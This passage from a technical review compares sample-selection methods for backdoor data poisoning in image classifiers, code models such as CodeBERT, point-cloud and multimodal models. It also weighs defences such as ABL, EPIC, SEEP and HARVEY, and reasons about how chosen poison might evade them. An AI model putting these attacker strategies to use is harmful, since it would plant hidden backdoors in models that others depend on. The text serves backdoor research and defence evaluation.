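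Much of the advantage comes from LPS's higher starting point. Its lead over random choice shrank, or turned into a deficit, in 13 of the 18 tests. With Blended, for example, fine-tuning cut the lead from 6.5 points to 1.4. The table is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that good selection makes an attack more resistant to defences. It doesn't show that LPS is unusually fragile either, because some shrinkage is unavoidable when a defence pushes every attack towards zero.

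Fine-tuning may also be a weak test. *BackdoorBench* suggests that when the poisoning rate is not very high, the model already fits the clean data very well, so training on more clean data hardly changes the weights. ABL reduced clean accuracy from about 94% to between 62% and 76% in these tests, which few defenders would accept.

### Why both findings can hold

CBS picks the images the surrogate model is least sure about, while LPS tends to pick images the model is confident about. Yet in most of its own tests, each method preserved more of the attack's effectiveness than random selection did.

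The two sets of experiments mostly test different properties of the poison. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for training samples that differ from others with the same label, so a sample's distance from the target class matters directly. The success of fine-tuning and pruning, which do not try to find poisoned samples, depends on how firmly the model has learned the backdoor. In the support-vector model, distant samples can strengthen that learning. A selector could therefore do well against repair and badly against outlier detection. Zhu and colleagues did not test LPS against spectral signatures or STRIP, so its resistance to them is unknown.

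Both teams used ABL and fine-pruning, but their results differ even on these shared defences. With BadNets and random choice, fine-pruning left an ASR of 75.2% in He and colleagues' experiments and 3.9% in Zhu and colleagues'. The poisoning rates were almost the same, but the victim models and their training differed, and perhaps also how heavily each team pruned. This 71-point gap is far larger than any difference between selectors.

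### Surviving attack success is not a detection rate

Neither team reports how many poisoned samples a defender would find. Two rates measure this, the share of poisoned samples a detector flags and the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for datasets with unequal classes, reports both for a range of existing detectors. In one test, spectral signatures flagged 93.1% of BadNets samples and 5.6% of clean ones, compared with 91.8% and 4.9% for Blended.

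At the BadNets rates, a defense facing 100 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 would find 93 of them and throw away about 2,800 clean pictures, so only about 3% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned. The rates would probably change with so few poisoned pictures, but the calculation shows why a defender needs both the true and false positive rates. Surviving ASR doesn't measure how many clean pictures are thrown away.

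A more effective selection could keep a higher attack success rate (ASR) after a defence without being any harder to detect. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 poisoned pictures whichever selection method the attacker used. The 20 that remain may still be more effective under one method than another. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 20 well-chosen pictures planted a much stronger backdoor than 20 random ones.

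The results for CBS raise a similar doubt. With 50 BadNets pictures and no defence, CBS had an ASR of 91.8%. With 100 pictures, its ASR was only 20.2% after the spectral signatures defence. If half of those pictures had escaped, ASR should have stayed much higher, unless the remaining ones were unusually weak. The defence probably found well over half of CBS's pictures, even though CBS did far better than random choice.

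### Tests since 2025

No published study seems to have measured detection for FUS, LPS and RD together. In 2025, *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* still listed the effect of selection on stealth among the things existing methods overlook. Yang and colleagues (August 2026) compared seven selectors, not including CBS, and their main results are ASRs on undefended models. Lee and colleagues (October 2026) compared selectors for code models by ASR and accuracy on clean tasks.

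*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), a study of malware detectors, comes closer to the question. It treats attack success and detectability as separate outcomes and examines the effect of poisoning harmless programs that resemble malware, though it mainly studies which values the trigger should use. Rare values may give a stronger backdoor, while values common in harmless programs may be harder to detect but less effective. Choosing samples involves the same kind of trade-off between effectiveness and detectability.

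### Fewer samples against less visible ones

None of these comparisons covers an attacker who uses a better selector to poison fewer samples. Lee and colleagues think this would help the attacker, because many defences rely on statistical traces that grow with the poisoning rate.

The disc model gives a rough idea of how the two effects compare. If a share q of the samples with the target label is poisoned and lies at distance d from the clean centre, the poison adds

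q(1 − q)d²

to the variance in that direction. Spectral signatures can find the right direction only if this addition makes it stand out from the natural variation of the class. With 100 poisoned pictures among 5,000 clean ones and d = 3, the poison adds 0.17 to a natural variance of 0.25. With 50 pictures it adds 0.09.

For small q, an attacker who needs half as many samples could place them about 1.4 times as far from the target class and add the same variance. Xia and colleagues estimated that FUS reduces the number of samples needed by 25% to 53%, so its samples could lie 15% to 46% further from the target class without making the poisoned direction easier to find. Once the defender has found that direction, though, the more distant samples are still easier to pick out.

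## Do the methods work with unaltered labels and on data other than images?

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs and false labels. A false label makes almost any poisoned picture hard to learn without the trigger, but clean-label attacks leave the labels correct. The scores also suit image classifiers that train from scratch for dozens of epochs, and many other models are not trained this way.

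### Why clean-label attacks need unusual pictures

In a clean-label attack with "airplane" as the target class, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of airplanes and leaves their labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this cuts the candidate pool from 45,000 pictures to 5,000. It also removes the conflict between picture and label that forces the model to use the trigger, so the model can learn a typical airplane from its wings and the sky behind it and ignore the trigger, a white square in the corner.

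The model learns little from a typical picture with the trigger because the cross-entropy gradient scales with the prediction error, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. If p is 0.99 for a typical airplane with the trigger, the error is 0.01. An airplane seen head-on in a dark hangar might have a p of 0.4 and an error of 0.6, which is 60 times as large. Training reduces this error, so the model is much more likely to learn the trigger from the unusual picture.

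Hard samples help clean-label attacks for a different reason than they help dirty-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack, a clear picture of a frog is hard to learn as an "airplane" because it contradicts its false label, whereas a clean-label sample is hard because it looks unlike other members of its own class.

In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by sorting the CIFAR-10 airplanes from easy to hard with EL2N, the prediction-error score that Paul and colleagues developed for clean data. They poisoned a tenth of the class with the SIG trigger, a pattern of stripes across the whole picture. ASR rose as they chose harder pictures.

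### Forgetting, loss and gradient length

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Gao and colleagues proposed three ways of finding hard samples for clean-label attacks in 2023: the loss, the gradient length and the number of forgetting events. All three need a surrogate model trained on every class. The surrogate can train on clean data because the attacker wants to know which airplanes are hard to recognise as airplanes. FUS instead counts how often the surrogate forgets samples that already carry the trigger and a false label.

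*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* compares the three scores, along with a fourth selector that also uses the classes with which the surrogate confuses each picture. These are the ASR results, in percent:

| Selection | BadNets, CIFAR-10 (1%) | Blended, CIFAR-10 (1%) | BadNets, CIFAR-100 (0.2%) | Blended, CIFAR-100 (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
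| Random | 37.2 | 53.4 | 7.5 | 40.5 |
| Loss | 52.7 | 59.4 | 17.8 | 46.6 |
| Gradient length | 52.6 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 53.0 |
| Forgetting events | 71.7 | 71.1 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Forgetting events with category weights (best version) | 82.1 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 73.5 |

Choosing samples by forgetting events raised ASR by 18 to 52 points over random choice, much more than FUS gained in most dirty-label tests. This may be partly because randomly chosen samples work so poorly in clean-label attacks. Choosing by forgetting events also worked better than choosing by loss in all four tests. Li and colleagues had found a similar advantage over choosing by final confidence in dirty-label attacks.

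The size of the gain from selecting images by loss is uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues selected 500 CIFAR-10 images this way and added a patch trigger, ASR rose from 45.0% to 87.6%. The table shows a gain of only 15 points for the same number of images. The two teams may have trained their surrogates for different lengths of time or used patches of different strength.

### Which wrong class does the model choose?

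A forgetting count treats all mistakes alike, whether the surrogate mistakes an airplane for a bird or for a frog. The category weights in the last row of the table give more credit for rare confusions. In the logarithmic version, the surrogate's forgetting events for the whole target class are first added up by the wrong class it chose. If N_k is the total for class k, each event involving that class has the weight

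w_k = 1 − ln(1 + N_k) / Σ ln(1 + N_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. A picture's score is the sum of the weights of its forgetting events.

If the surrogate forgets airplanes 999 times as birds, 99 times as ships and 9 times as frogs, the weights are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. An airplane forgotten four times as a bird scores 2.0, while one forgotten once as a ship and twice as a frog scores 2.33, although it has fewer forgetting events.

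The researchers call this factor category diversity, but the printed formula doesn't give a picture a higher score for variety in its wrong classes. An airplane forgotten three times as a frog scores 2.5, while one forgotten once as each of the three wrong classes scores 2.0. Any added variety must come from the selected set as a whole, which will contain more pictures that resemble rare wrong classes.

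The table also overstates the method's gains, because the last row shows the best of four weighting formulas for each column. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, another formula reached only 68.7%, below plain forgetting events. On CIFAR-100 at 0.2%, the exponential formula did worse than plain forgetting events with both triggers. An attacker would have to choose the formula on a surrogate. The researchers suggest using trigger size as a guide, since category information helped more when the trigger covered more of the picture.

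The same work also tests a selector meant to hide the trigger from people. It chooses pictures that already look similar to the trigger in the place where it will go. Although the trigger changes these pictures very little, the backdoor was no weaker. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of BadNets barely changed, from 20.5% to 21.3%, and at a rate of 2.5% it rose from 34.1% to 70.4%. The researchers suggest that the trigger competes less with the ordinary features of the class when the two look alike, but they did not test this explanation separately.

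### LPS with the SIG trigger

Zhu and colleagues included SIG in their tests of LPS, the mask-based selector. On CIFAR-10, with 0.216% of the training images poisoned (108 images), ASR was 12.0% with random selection, 16.1% with FUS and 32.7% with LPS. Even with LPS, the attack failed on about two-thirds of the triggered images.

In the dirty-label tests, much of LPS's lead over FUS came from leaving out the target class and taking equal numbers of samples from the other classes. A clean-label attack has only one class to choose from, so neither rule can explain the 16.6-point lead in that setting. That lead must come from the LPS score itself or from the way the surrogate trains between rounds.

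The label is the same with and without the trigger, so the LPS score becomes

s = ln p(clean picture) − ln p(triggered picture),

where both probabilities are for the true class. The score is high when the trigger makes a recognisable airplane hard to recognise. If the trigger lowers the probability of "airplane" from 0.95 to 0.10, the score is 2.25. An odd airplane that falls from 0.30 to 0.20 scores only 0.41. EL2N on clean pictures would put the odd airplane first.

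The two selectors therefore choose different pictures, but both tend to pick ones that the surrogate classifies poorly once the trigger is added. The remaining error is large on those pictures. No published test seems to compare the two selectors directly, and which works better probably depends on how much the trigger disturbs the picture.

### An attacker who sees only one class

Forgetting counts and LPS require training data from all the classes. Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies data for the target class and sees no other data, such as a person who contributes their own photographs to a face-recognition dataset. This attacker can't use either method because they can't train a surrogate to distinguish the classes.

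Their main solution uses a pretrained encoder. The attacker encodes every picture in the class and scores each one by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ [1 − sim(x, x_i)],

where sim is the cosine similarity of the features. The attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores, which are the ones least like the rest of the class. This distance had a correlation of 0.50 with EL2N among the CIFAR-10 airplanes, so it identifies some of the same hard pictures without training a model.

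The attacker can instead borrow other classes from an unrelated dataset, train a surrogate model to distinguish the target class from the borrowed images, and poison the target-class images with the highest loss. The attacker can keep the borrowed classes separate or merge them into one.

With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of the target class, ASR on an 18-layer ResNet was as follows, in percent:

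| Selection | Data the attacker needs | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Target class | 45.0 | 37.6 | 60.5 |
| Encoder trained without labels | Target class | 91.7 | 52.9 | 80.6 |
| Encoder trained with labels | Target class | 92.1 | 60.9 | 85.4 |
| Borrowed data, separate classes | Target class and other data | 81.3 | 56.9 | 80.8 |
| Borrowed data, one class | Target class and other data | 80.8 | 57.3 | 79.1 |
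| Loss, following Gao and colleagues | All classes | 87.6 | 58.2 | 80.8 |

Having data from the other classes gave the attacker little advantage. With all three triggers, choosing samples with the encoder trained with labels worked better than choosing them by the loss of a surrogate trained on the full dataset. The encoder trained without labels did worse than the surrogate with Blended, at 52.9% against 58.2%. Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite, but the 66.5% they give in that comparison matches their result for twice as many poisoned images.

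The attacker doesn't need access to the whole target class. When the attacker could access only a fifth of the class and poisoned 250 images, choosing them with the encoder method raised SIG's attack success rate from 45.3% to 68.9%.

Results were weaker on a set of German traffic signs, which look less like the pictures the encoders were trained on. With 150 signs poisoned, using the encoder trained without labels raised the ASR of SIG from 48.1% to 57.1%. The ASR of BadNets rose from 5.8% to only 10.9%, so that attack still failed. When the victim was a 19-layer VGG network, borrowing separate classes lowered the ASR from 26.4% to 20.2% with Blended and from 33.9% to 29.0% with SIG.

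### Easy pictures can defeat a strong trigger

Narcissus is a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger and needs very few poisoned samples. Nguyen and colleagues kept its trigger and changed only which 25 CIFAR-10 images they poisoned. The mean attack success rate over three runs was 56.2% for random images, 89.7% for hard ones and 13.1% for easy ones.

The loss was even greater on Tiny-ImageNet. Narcissus reached 90.4% with random pictures and 95.8% with hard ones, but only 1.9% with easy ones. An optimised trigger does not help if the model can fit every poisoned picture without it. The gain from hard pictures was small because random choice already worked well, which also limits how much selectors can gain in dirty-label attacks.

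In a clean-label attack, isolated pictures work best, which reverses the advice for choosing pictures with an encoder in a dirty-label attack. There, Yang and colleagues' best selector chose the picture nearest the centre of each group, and a rule favouring isolated pictures did worse than random choice. A central picture of a frog is useful when falsely labelled as an airplane because it doesn't look like one, but a central picture of an airplane with its true label is useless.

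The most isolated pictures could still resemble one another, depending on how many neighbours (k) are used to score them. SIG's attack success rate was 82.4% with k = 5 and 77.3% with k = 5,000, the size of the class. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small k better separates local outliers from ordinary pictures. It may also help avoid choosing near-copies, because a picture with five near-copies gets a low score even if all six are far from the rest of the class.

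Selecting hard pictures had no consistent effect on detection. When the spectral signatures detector removed about half of the clean pictures, it caught 32.8% of randomly chosen BadNets samples and 58.0% of those chosen with the encoder. With Blended, the figures were 75.6% and 53.2%. Removing half of the data at random would catch about half of the poison, so the detector was of little use against BadNets with either selection method.

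### Point clouds and multimodal models

Wu and colleagues tested RD selection on point clouds, which represent a solid object as a list of points in space. It worked on ModelNet40, which contains computer-designed shapes in 40 classes, but gave weak results on ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects.

The difference between the datasets may explain this. Real scans have missing parts and background clutter, so a surrogate may give a triggered chair a high RD score because the scan is poor. The score can't distinguish this case from a clear scan of a chair whose shape contradicts the target label. RD has the same weakness with mislabelled photographs, but ordinary image benchmarks contain few of them.

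Multimodal models combine different kinds of input, such as a picture and a question about it. In 2024, Han and colleagues, some of whom had worked on RD, introduced the Backdoor Gradient Score for attacks on these models. According to Lee and colleagues, the score uses gradients and their interactions across input types. The attacker can calculate it early in training, then use it in the same filter-and-refill loop as FUS and RD.

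This keeps the idea behind RD, that a sample's early gradient indicates how much the model will learn from it. But the score requires several kinds of input, so Lee and colleagues left it out of their tests on code. The score also measures the sample's whole pull towards the target, without separating the trigger's contribution from that of the rest of the sample.

### Models of computer code

Lee and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of sample selection for attacks on code models. They mainly attacked CodeBERT, a network already trained on a large amount of code and text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task such as deciding whether a program contains a security flaw. The five triggers were small changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. Three add a statement that does nothing, one changes a name and one rewrites a number.

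Some image selectors could not be used at all, because high-frequency energy has no clear equivalent in a sequence of words and symbols. FUS, FUS++, RD and PFS are built around a single target label, so they can work when the model chooses between labels, but the researchers found no direct way to apply them when the model writes code.

For flaw detection, the attacker wanted the model to classify flawed programs as safe. The table gives the mean ASR (in percent) over the five triggers, calculated from the individual results. TNCS, the researchers' own selector, scores a sample by how much neutralising the trigger changes the model's support for the target.

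| Selector | 0.1% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.8 | 82.9 | 93.1 |
| FUS | 68.9 | 84.6 | 93.1 |
| FUS++ | 66.9 | 86.0 | 92.7 |
| RD | 67.2 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| PFS | 65.0 | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| TNCS | 72.0 | 84.8 | 96.1 |

An unpoisoned model mistakenly classified 57.0% of the same programs as safe, so only the part of each figure above 57.0% is due to the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, random choice added about 7 points and TNCS about 15. At 0.3%, TNCS was no better on average than FUS++. TNCS's lead at 0.5% came almost entirely from the trigger that rewrites a number. With that trigger, TNCS reached 87.2%, random choice 84.5%, and the four published selectors between 57.0% and 75.0%.

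#### Forgetting counts lose their resolution

The surrogate forgot very few poisoned programs. With every trigger, at most 4.8% had two forgetting events and none had three. With the trigger that changes a name, 96.4% had no forgetting events. In Xia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the network forgot 16.9% of poisoned images at least twice.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of training. Xia and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, while fine-tuning a code model takes three to five. With so few epochs, the count is zero for nearly every candidate and can't be used to rank them, so the search mostly discards and replaces samples at random. Lee and colleagues expect the same problem wherever people fine-tune pretrained models.

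Part of the reason is that, with one check per epoch, five epochs allow at most two forgetting events. An attacker could get a finer count by checking several times in each epoch, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would make the count useful.

FUS also did better than this explanation implies. At 0.1%, its mean ASR was five points above random choice and slightly above RD. Results vary a lot between runs, so this may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that RD replaces forgetting counts at low poisoning rates. Each FUS search took 4.3 hours, compared with 56 minutes for RD.

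#### RD and PFS fail with some triggers

The selectors differed more on clone detection, in which the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The attacker wanted the model to miss matching pairs, and an unpoisoned model missed about 8% of them. With two of the five triggers, RD left the miss rate at about 8% at every poisoning rate, so it planted no measurable backdoor. With the same triggers, random choice raised the miss rate to 99.6% and 79.3% at the highest poisoning rates tested.

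Lee and colleagues explain that RD selects the pairs the surrogate most confidently classifies as matches. The code is then strong evidence against the attacker's label, and the trigger has too little influence to overcome it. In image attacks, this conflict was expected to make the model rely on the trigger. In He and colleagues' model of two discs, either outcome is possible, depending on whether the trigger moves the sample out of its original class. Short fine-tuning may make failure more likely, because the model has little time to fit a few contradictory samples.

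PFS, which compares each sample's features with and without the trigger, reached between 98.6% and 100% with the three triggers that add a statement. With the trigger that rewrites a number, it stayed within about a point of the unpoisoned model. That change is so small that nearly every candidate has the same similarity, so PFS has no basis for ranking them. TNCS worked with all five triggers, though PFS matched or beat it on the three that add a statement.

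The finding that RD works best early in the surrogate's training carried over from images. RD's ASR was highest when the surrogate trained for a single epoch, and longer training generally made the selection worse. A pretrained model reaches the useful period sooner.

### Forgetting events in distillation

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) studies an attacker who publishes a teacher with a backdoor, which then passes to students that other people train on their own clean data. The attacker controls the teacher's training, so the number of poisoned samples matters much less than in data poisoning. Wang and Zhao poisoned 30% of the attacker's data.

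They counted forgetting events while training a clean teacher, then poisoned either the most or the least forgotten samples. They expected the choice to trade backdoor strength against clean accuracy. The least forgotten samples usually lie far from the boundary between classes, so attaching the trigger to them should distort the model more. These are the results on 50 classes of ImageNet, in percent, with three kinds of distillation:

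| Poisoned samples | Teacher, ASR | Teacher, clean accuracy | Student ASR, imitating outputs | Student ASR, imitating features | Student ASR, imitating relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9 | 71.7 | 81.4 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Most forgotten | 97.7 | 71.3 | 79.1 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Least forgotten | 99.8 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 93.5 | 89.1 |

The teacher showed a small trade-off in the expected direction. Choosing the least forgotten samples instead of the most forgotten raised its ASR by 2.1 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4. The students showed no clear pattern. With the least forgotten samples, their ASR was slightly higher in two kinds of distillation and much lower in the third.

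Random selection beat both on every measure in the table. Wang and Zhao recommend it, and suggest that the most forgotten samples include noisy pictures that make fine-tuning unstable. A mixture of easy and hard samples may also cover the data better than either extreme. With 30% of the data poisoned, selection could do little to help anyway.

### Which signals carry over?

The signal that transfers best across settings is the error that remains after the attacker adds the trigger, measured early in training. It explains why unusual pictures help in clean-label attacks and why typical pictures of other classes help in many dirty-label attacks. Higher error helps only up to a point, since RD's failures on clone detection suggest that a model may never learn samples that contradict the target label too strongly.

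Distance in an encoder's features carries over only if the attacker reverses its use. Forgetting counts work with both true and false labels, but they require a training run long enough for the model to learn and forget samples repeatedly. Scores that compare a sample with and without its trigger require a trigger whose effect varies between samples. An attacker can easily check the last two conditions by looking at the spread of the scores before planting anything, and Lee and colleagues recommend such a check for forgetting events. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right. In clone detection, RD could rank the pairs but still did worse than random selection.

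## Can defenders use the same scores to find poisoned samples?

A defender who trains the model can calculate some of the scores that attackers use. A poisoned sample already has its trigger and false label when the defender receives it, so the defender can apply the RD score's formula by measuring the model's prediction error on every sample. The defender can't calculate the LPS score because it also requires the original clean image.

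A high error early in training is ambiguous, because a sample labelled "airplane" could be a poisoned picture of a frog or just an odd picture of an airplane. Many defences therefore look for samples with unusually low error later in training, because poisoned samples become easy once the model has learned the trigger.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss. The loss fell faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones in all nine attacks. In six of them, the loss on the poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs.

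Low loss alone is a poor filter, because the model soon fits many clean pictures too. When the researchers took the 1% of samples with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of them carried the BadNets trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) widens the gap by training on a modified loss,

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

where ℓ is the usual loss on a sample and γ is 0.5. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of about 0.61, so clean samples tend to stay near that level, while poisoned samples fall too fast for the threshold to hold them. With this change, every sample in the lowest 1% was poisoned.

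The whole procedure takes 100 epochs:

1. Train for 20 epochs on the modified loss.
2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
4. Train for another 20 epochs, lowering the loss on the other samples and raising it on the isolated ones.

The last step makes the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class. Deleting the isolated samples and retraining from scratch still left BadNets with an ASR of 100%, compared with 3.0% after unlearning, because nine-tenths of the poisoned samples remained in the training set. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered mean ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%.

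ABL also worked when 1% of the data was poisoned, but its fixed isolation rate is a problem when the attacker poisons less. If an attacker poisons 100 of 50,000 pictures, ABL still isolates 500. At least 400 of those are clean, and ABL's last step teaches the model to misclassify them. If Zhu and colleagues kept the usual 1% isolation rate, this may explain why ABL reduced clean accuracy so much in their tests, where the attacker poisoned 108 pictures.

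### Dropping samples with isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) designed EPIC, the defence in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, mainly for poisoning without a trigger. In these attacks, small changes to the training pictures make the model misclassify one particular test picture. They tested EPIC against three such attacks (Gradient Matching, Bullseye Polytope and Feature Collision) and one backdoor, Sleeper Agent, which poisons pictures through small pixel changes and leaves their labels correct.

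When the victim trained a network from scratch, the researchers found that Gradient Matching needed only 8% of its 500 poisoned samples, or about 40, to succeed. In transfer learning, where the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network, the attack needed around 90% of its samples. In both settings, the gradients of the samples the attack needed differed from those of the rest of their class and from each other.

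EPIC looks for samples that are alone in this sense. After 10 to 30 epochs of normal training, the defender picks representative samples from each class, called medoids, whose gradients lie as close as possible to those of the whole class. The defender then assigns every sample to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no sample but itself. Training continues, and the defender repeats the search every few epochs.

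When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, EPIC lowered Gradient Matching's success rate from 45% to 1% and Sleeper Agent's from 78.5% to 11.6%. Clean accuracy fell by about five or six percentage points. Dropping the samples with the highest loss worked less well because it removed more clean samples and missed many of the effective poisoned ones. The effective samples were therefore not simply the hardest, contrary to what the reasoning behind RD and LPS might suggest, though Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent work differently from BadNets and Blended.

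### From a few seeds to the rest of the poison

A defence can also combine learning speed with feature distance. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, did this for text classifiers. They fine-tune a model on the suspect data for three epochs and score each sample by the average over epochs of

1 / (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label. The score is 10 when p is 0.9 and 1,000 when p is 0.999, so it separates samples that all look almost certain.

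The defender starts a set of suspected samples with the 1% that have the highest scores, called seeds. The defender finds the five nearest neighbours of each seed in the model's last hidden layer, adds them to the set and searches again around the enlarged set. The search stops when the new samples lie in regions where the seeds are sparse. The defender then removes all the suspected samples and trains a new model.

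The main tests used four text datasets, four kinds of trigger and a poisoning rate of 20%. On average, SEEP missed between 0.3% and 2.4% of the poisoned samples, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 13.4% of the clean ones. On movie reviews, SEEP reduced mean ASR from 98.4% to 12.3%, compared with 47.7% under ABL.

The neighbour search matters most for triggers that the model learns slowly. For one attack that replaces words with synonyms, the ASR on the movie reviews was 95.6% when the defender removed samples by learning speed alone. It was 29.4% when the defender added the neighbour search and removed the same number of samples.

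Defences that start from a few suspected samples work less well at lower poisoning rates. Against the synonym attack on a question-answering dataset, ABL left an attack success rate of 0.2% when 5% of the samples were poisoned. When only 1% were poisoned, ABL left a success rate of 93.9% because it isolated the wrong samples, while SEEP left 29.6%. Below 1%, SEEP uses more seeds than there are poisoned samples, so some of the seeds must be clean.

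### Defences since 2025

Later defences mostly refine the split between clean and poisoned samples. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), one successor to ABL adjusts this split during training, and another gradually reduces the number of clean samples it mistakenly isolates.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents HARVEY, which trains a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it as a detector. HARVEY first takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. It trains a new model on that half and makes it unlearn the other half, then splits the whole dataset again with the new model. After 20 rounds, the model has learned the backdoor well and the ordinary task badly. It gives high probability to the labels of poisoned samples and low probability to those of most clean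 ones. Clean samples of the target class also get high probability, so HARVEY uses the first round's model, which can still partly classify ordinary pictures, to pick out many of them for the defender to keep.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, HARVEY found an average of 99.7% of the poisoned samples across six attacks. The final models had a mean attack success rate of 0.9% and almost the same clean accuracy as undefended ones, although about a third of the samples HARVEY removed were clean. Low poisoning rates might again be harder. The first model is trained on half the data, and selecting that half can at most double the share of poison. A 10% share could rise to 20%, but a 0.2% share could rise only to 0.4%, so the model would learn much less about the backdoor.

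The same experiments included older defences, and ABL did less well than in its original tests. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the mean ASR under ABL was 11.2%, but it was 55.8% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture. On Tiny-ImageNet, the Blended attack kept an ASR of nearly 100% under ABL.

DBD, another older defence, relies on poisoned samples being hard to learn. It first trains the network without labels, so that the features of a frog with a trigger still resemble those of other frogs, and then trains only the last layer with labels. A frog labelled "airplane" should then have a high loss, and DBD flags the half of the data with the highest loss as suspect. On CIFAR-10 this half contained 60% of the poisoned samples, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. On Tiny-ImageNet it contained only 1.4%, so nearly all the poisoned samples were in the easier half.

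Both signs therefore depend on the attack and the data. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) similarly criticizes ABL, arguing that fast learning appears mainly early in training and that ABL's designers did not consider different types of attack. The second point is a little harsh, since the designers plotted nine attacks and noted that some slowed the fall in loss.

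Defenders can also detect poisoned samples in models that take both pictures and text. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) combines trajectories in the model's output scores with evidence from its attention, which reflects the parts of the input it relies on. On a set of science questions, its F1 score (which combines the share of poisoned samples a detector finds with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) was 87.3% for a trigger placed before the text and 77.2% for one hidden in the sentence structure. An attention-based detector scored 81.0% and 4.2% on the same two triggers.

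### How would deliberate selection change the results?

Of the defences described here, only ABL has appeared in the selector experiments covered earlier. What follows about EPIC, SEEP and DBD is inference.

A selector that prefers slowly learned samples should weaken ABL, and the measurements partly support this. Under ABL, LPS's lead over random choice grew with Blended and Trojan-WM but shrank with BadNets, while FUS gained little or nothing. CBS also beat random choice, but slow learning may not be the reason, because the boundary samples it picks start with a fairly high probability of the target class. All these experiments measured ASR, not how many poisoned samples ABL isolated.

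The attacker's advantage may not last until the defender isolates samples. RD selects samples that are hard after six epochs, but Wu and colleagues believe that a surrogate has almost fitted the most influential ones by about epoch 15. ABL isolates samples at epoch 20, when the influential ones could have some of the lowest losses in the dataset. Li, Koren and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned samples falls faster in stronger attacks, so a selector that strengthens the backdoor may make the poison easier to isolate.

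For EPIC, the obvious prediction is that a selector favouring large gradients exposes its choices. But EPIC looks for gradients that are alone, and a large gradient can have plenty of company. To save computation, it uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which is

Wᵀ(p − t),

where W holds the weights of that layer and p − t is the same prediction error as in the RD score. Suppose an attacker poisons 20 frogs and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "airplane". The error p − t is then 0.9 for "frog" and −0.9 for "airplane" in every case, so all 20 have the same gradient. It is far from those of clean airplanes, but EPIC would keep most or all of the frogs because they form a group.

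RD and LPS might therefore escape EPIC when they choose many similar pictures. DFCS spreads 20 choices over the whole candidate pool, so each poisoned picture would have fewer similar poisoned pictures near it and EPIC would be more likely to remove it. In either case, EPIC might miss a poisoned sample once the model has fitted it, because the sample's gradient shrinks towards zero and looks like that of an easy clean sample.

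SEEP needs only a few quickly learned samples to start its search. To evade it, a selector would have to make nearly all of the poisoned samples slow to learn, or scatter them so that the search can't get from one to the next. CBS might instead interfere by placing poisoned samples close to clean members of the target class, which could make the search stop too early or flag many clean samples.

DBD should find typical frogs more easily than birds that resemble airplanes, so the samples that LPS and RD tend to select would be easier to detect where DBD's assumption holds. ABL may miss samples that stay hard to learn, but DBD may catch them. A defender who checked both the lowest-loss and highest-loss samples would make poisoned samples harder to hide, but would also discard more clean data.

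### Testing a defence against several selectors

A defence tested only on randomly chosen poison may look stronger than it is. Zhao and Wressnegger say they chose their poisoned samples at random. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evaluations of 183 backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. BadNets and Blended were the most common test attacks.

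The usual poisoning rates add to the problem, because defences are mostly tested at rates where random choice already gives a strong attack and the attacker needs too many samples to be very selective. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates and that only about 5% of the papers used 0.5%. Most experiments with selectors use 1% or less, and several stay below 0.2%.

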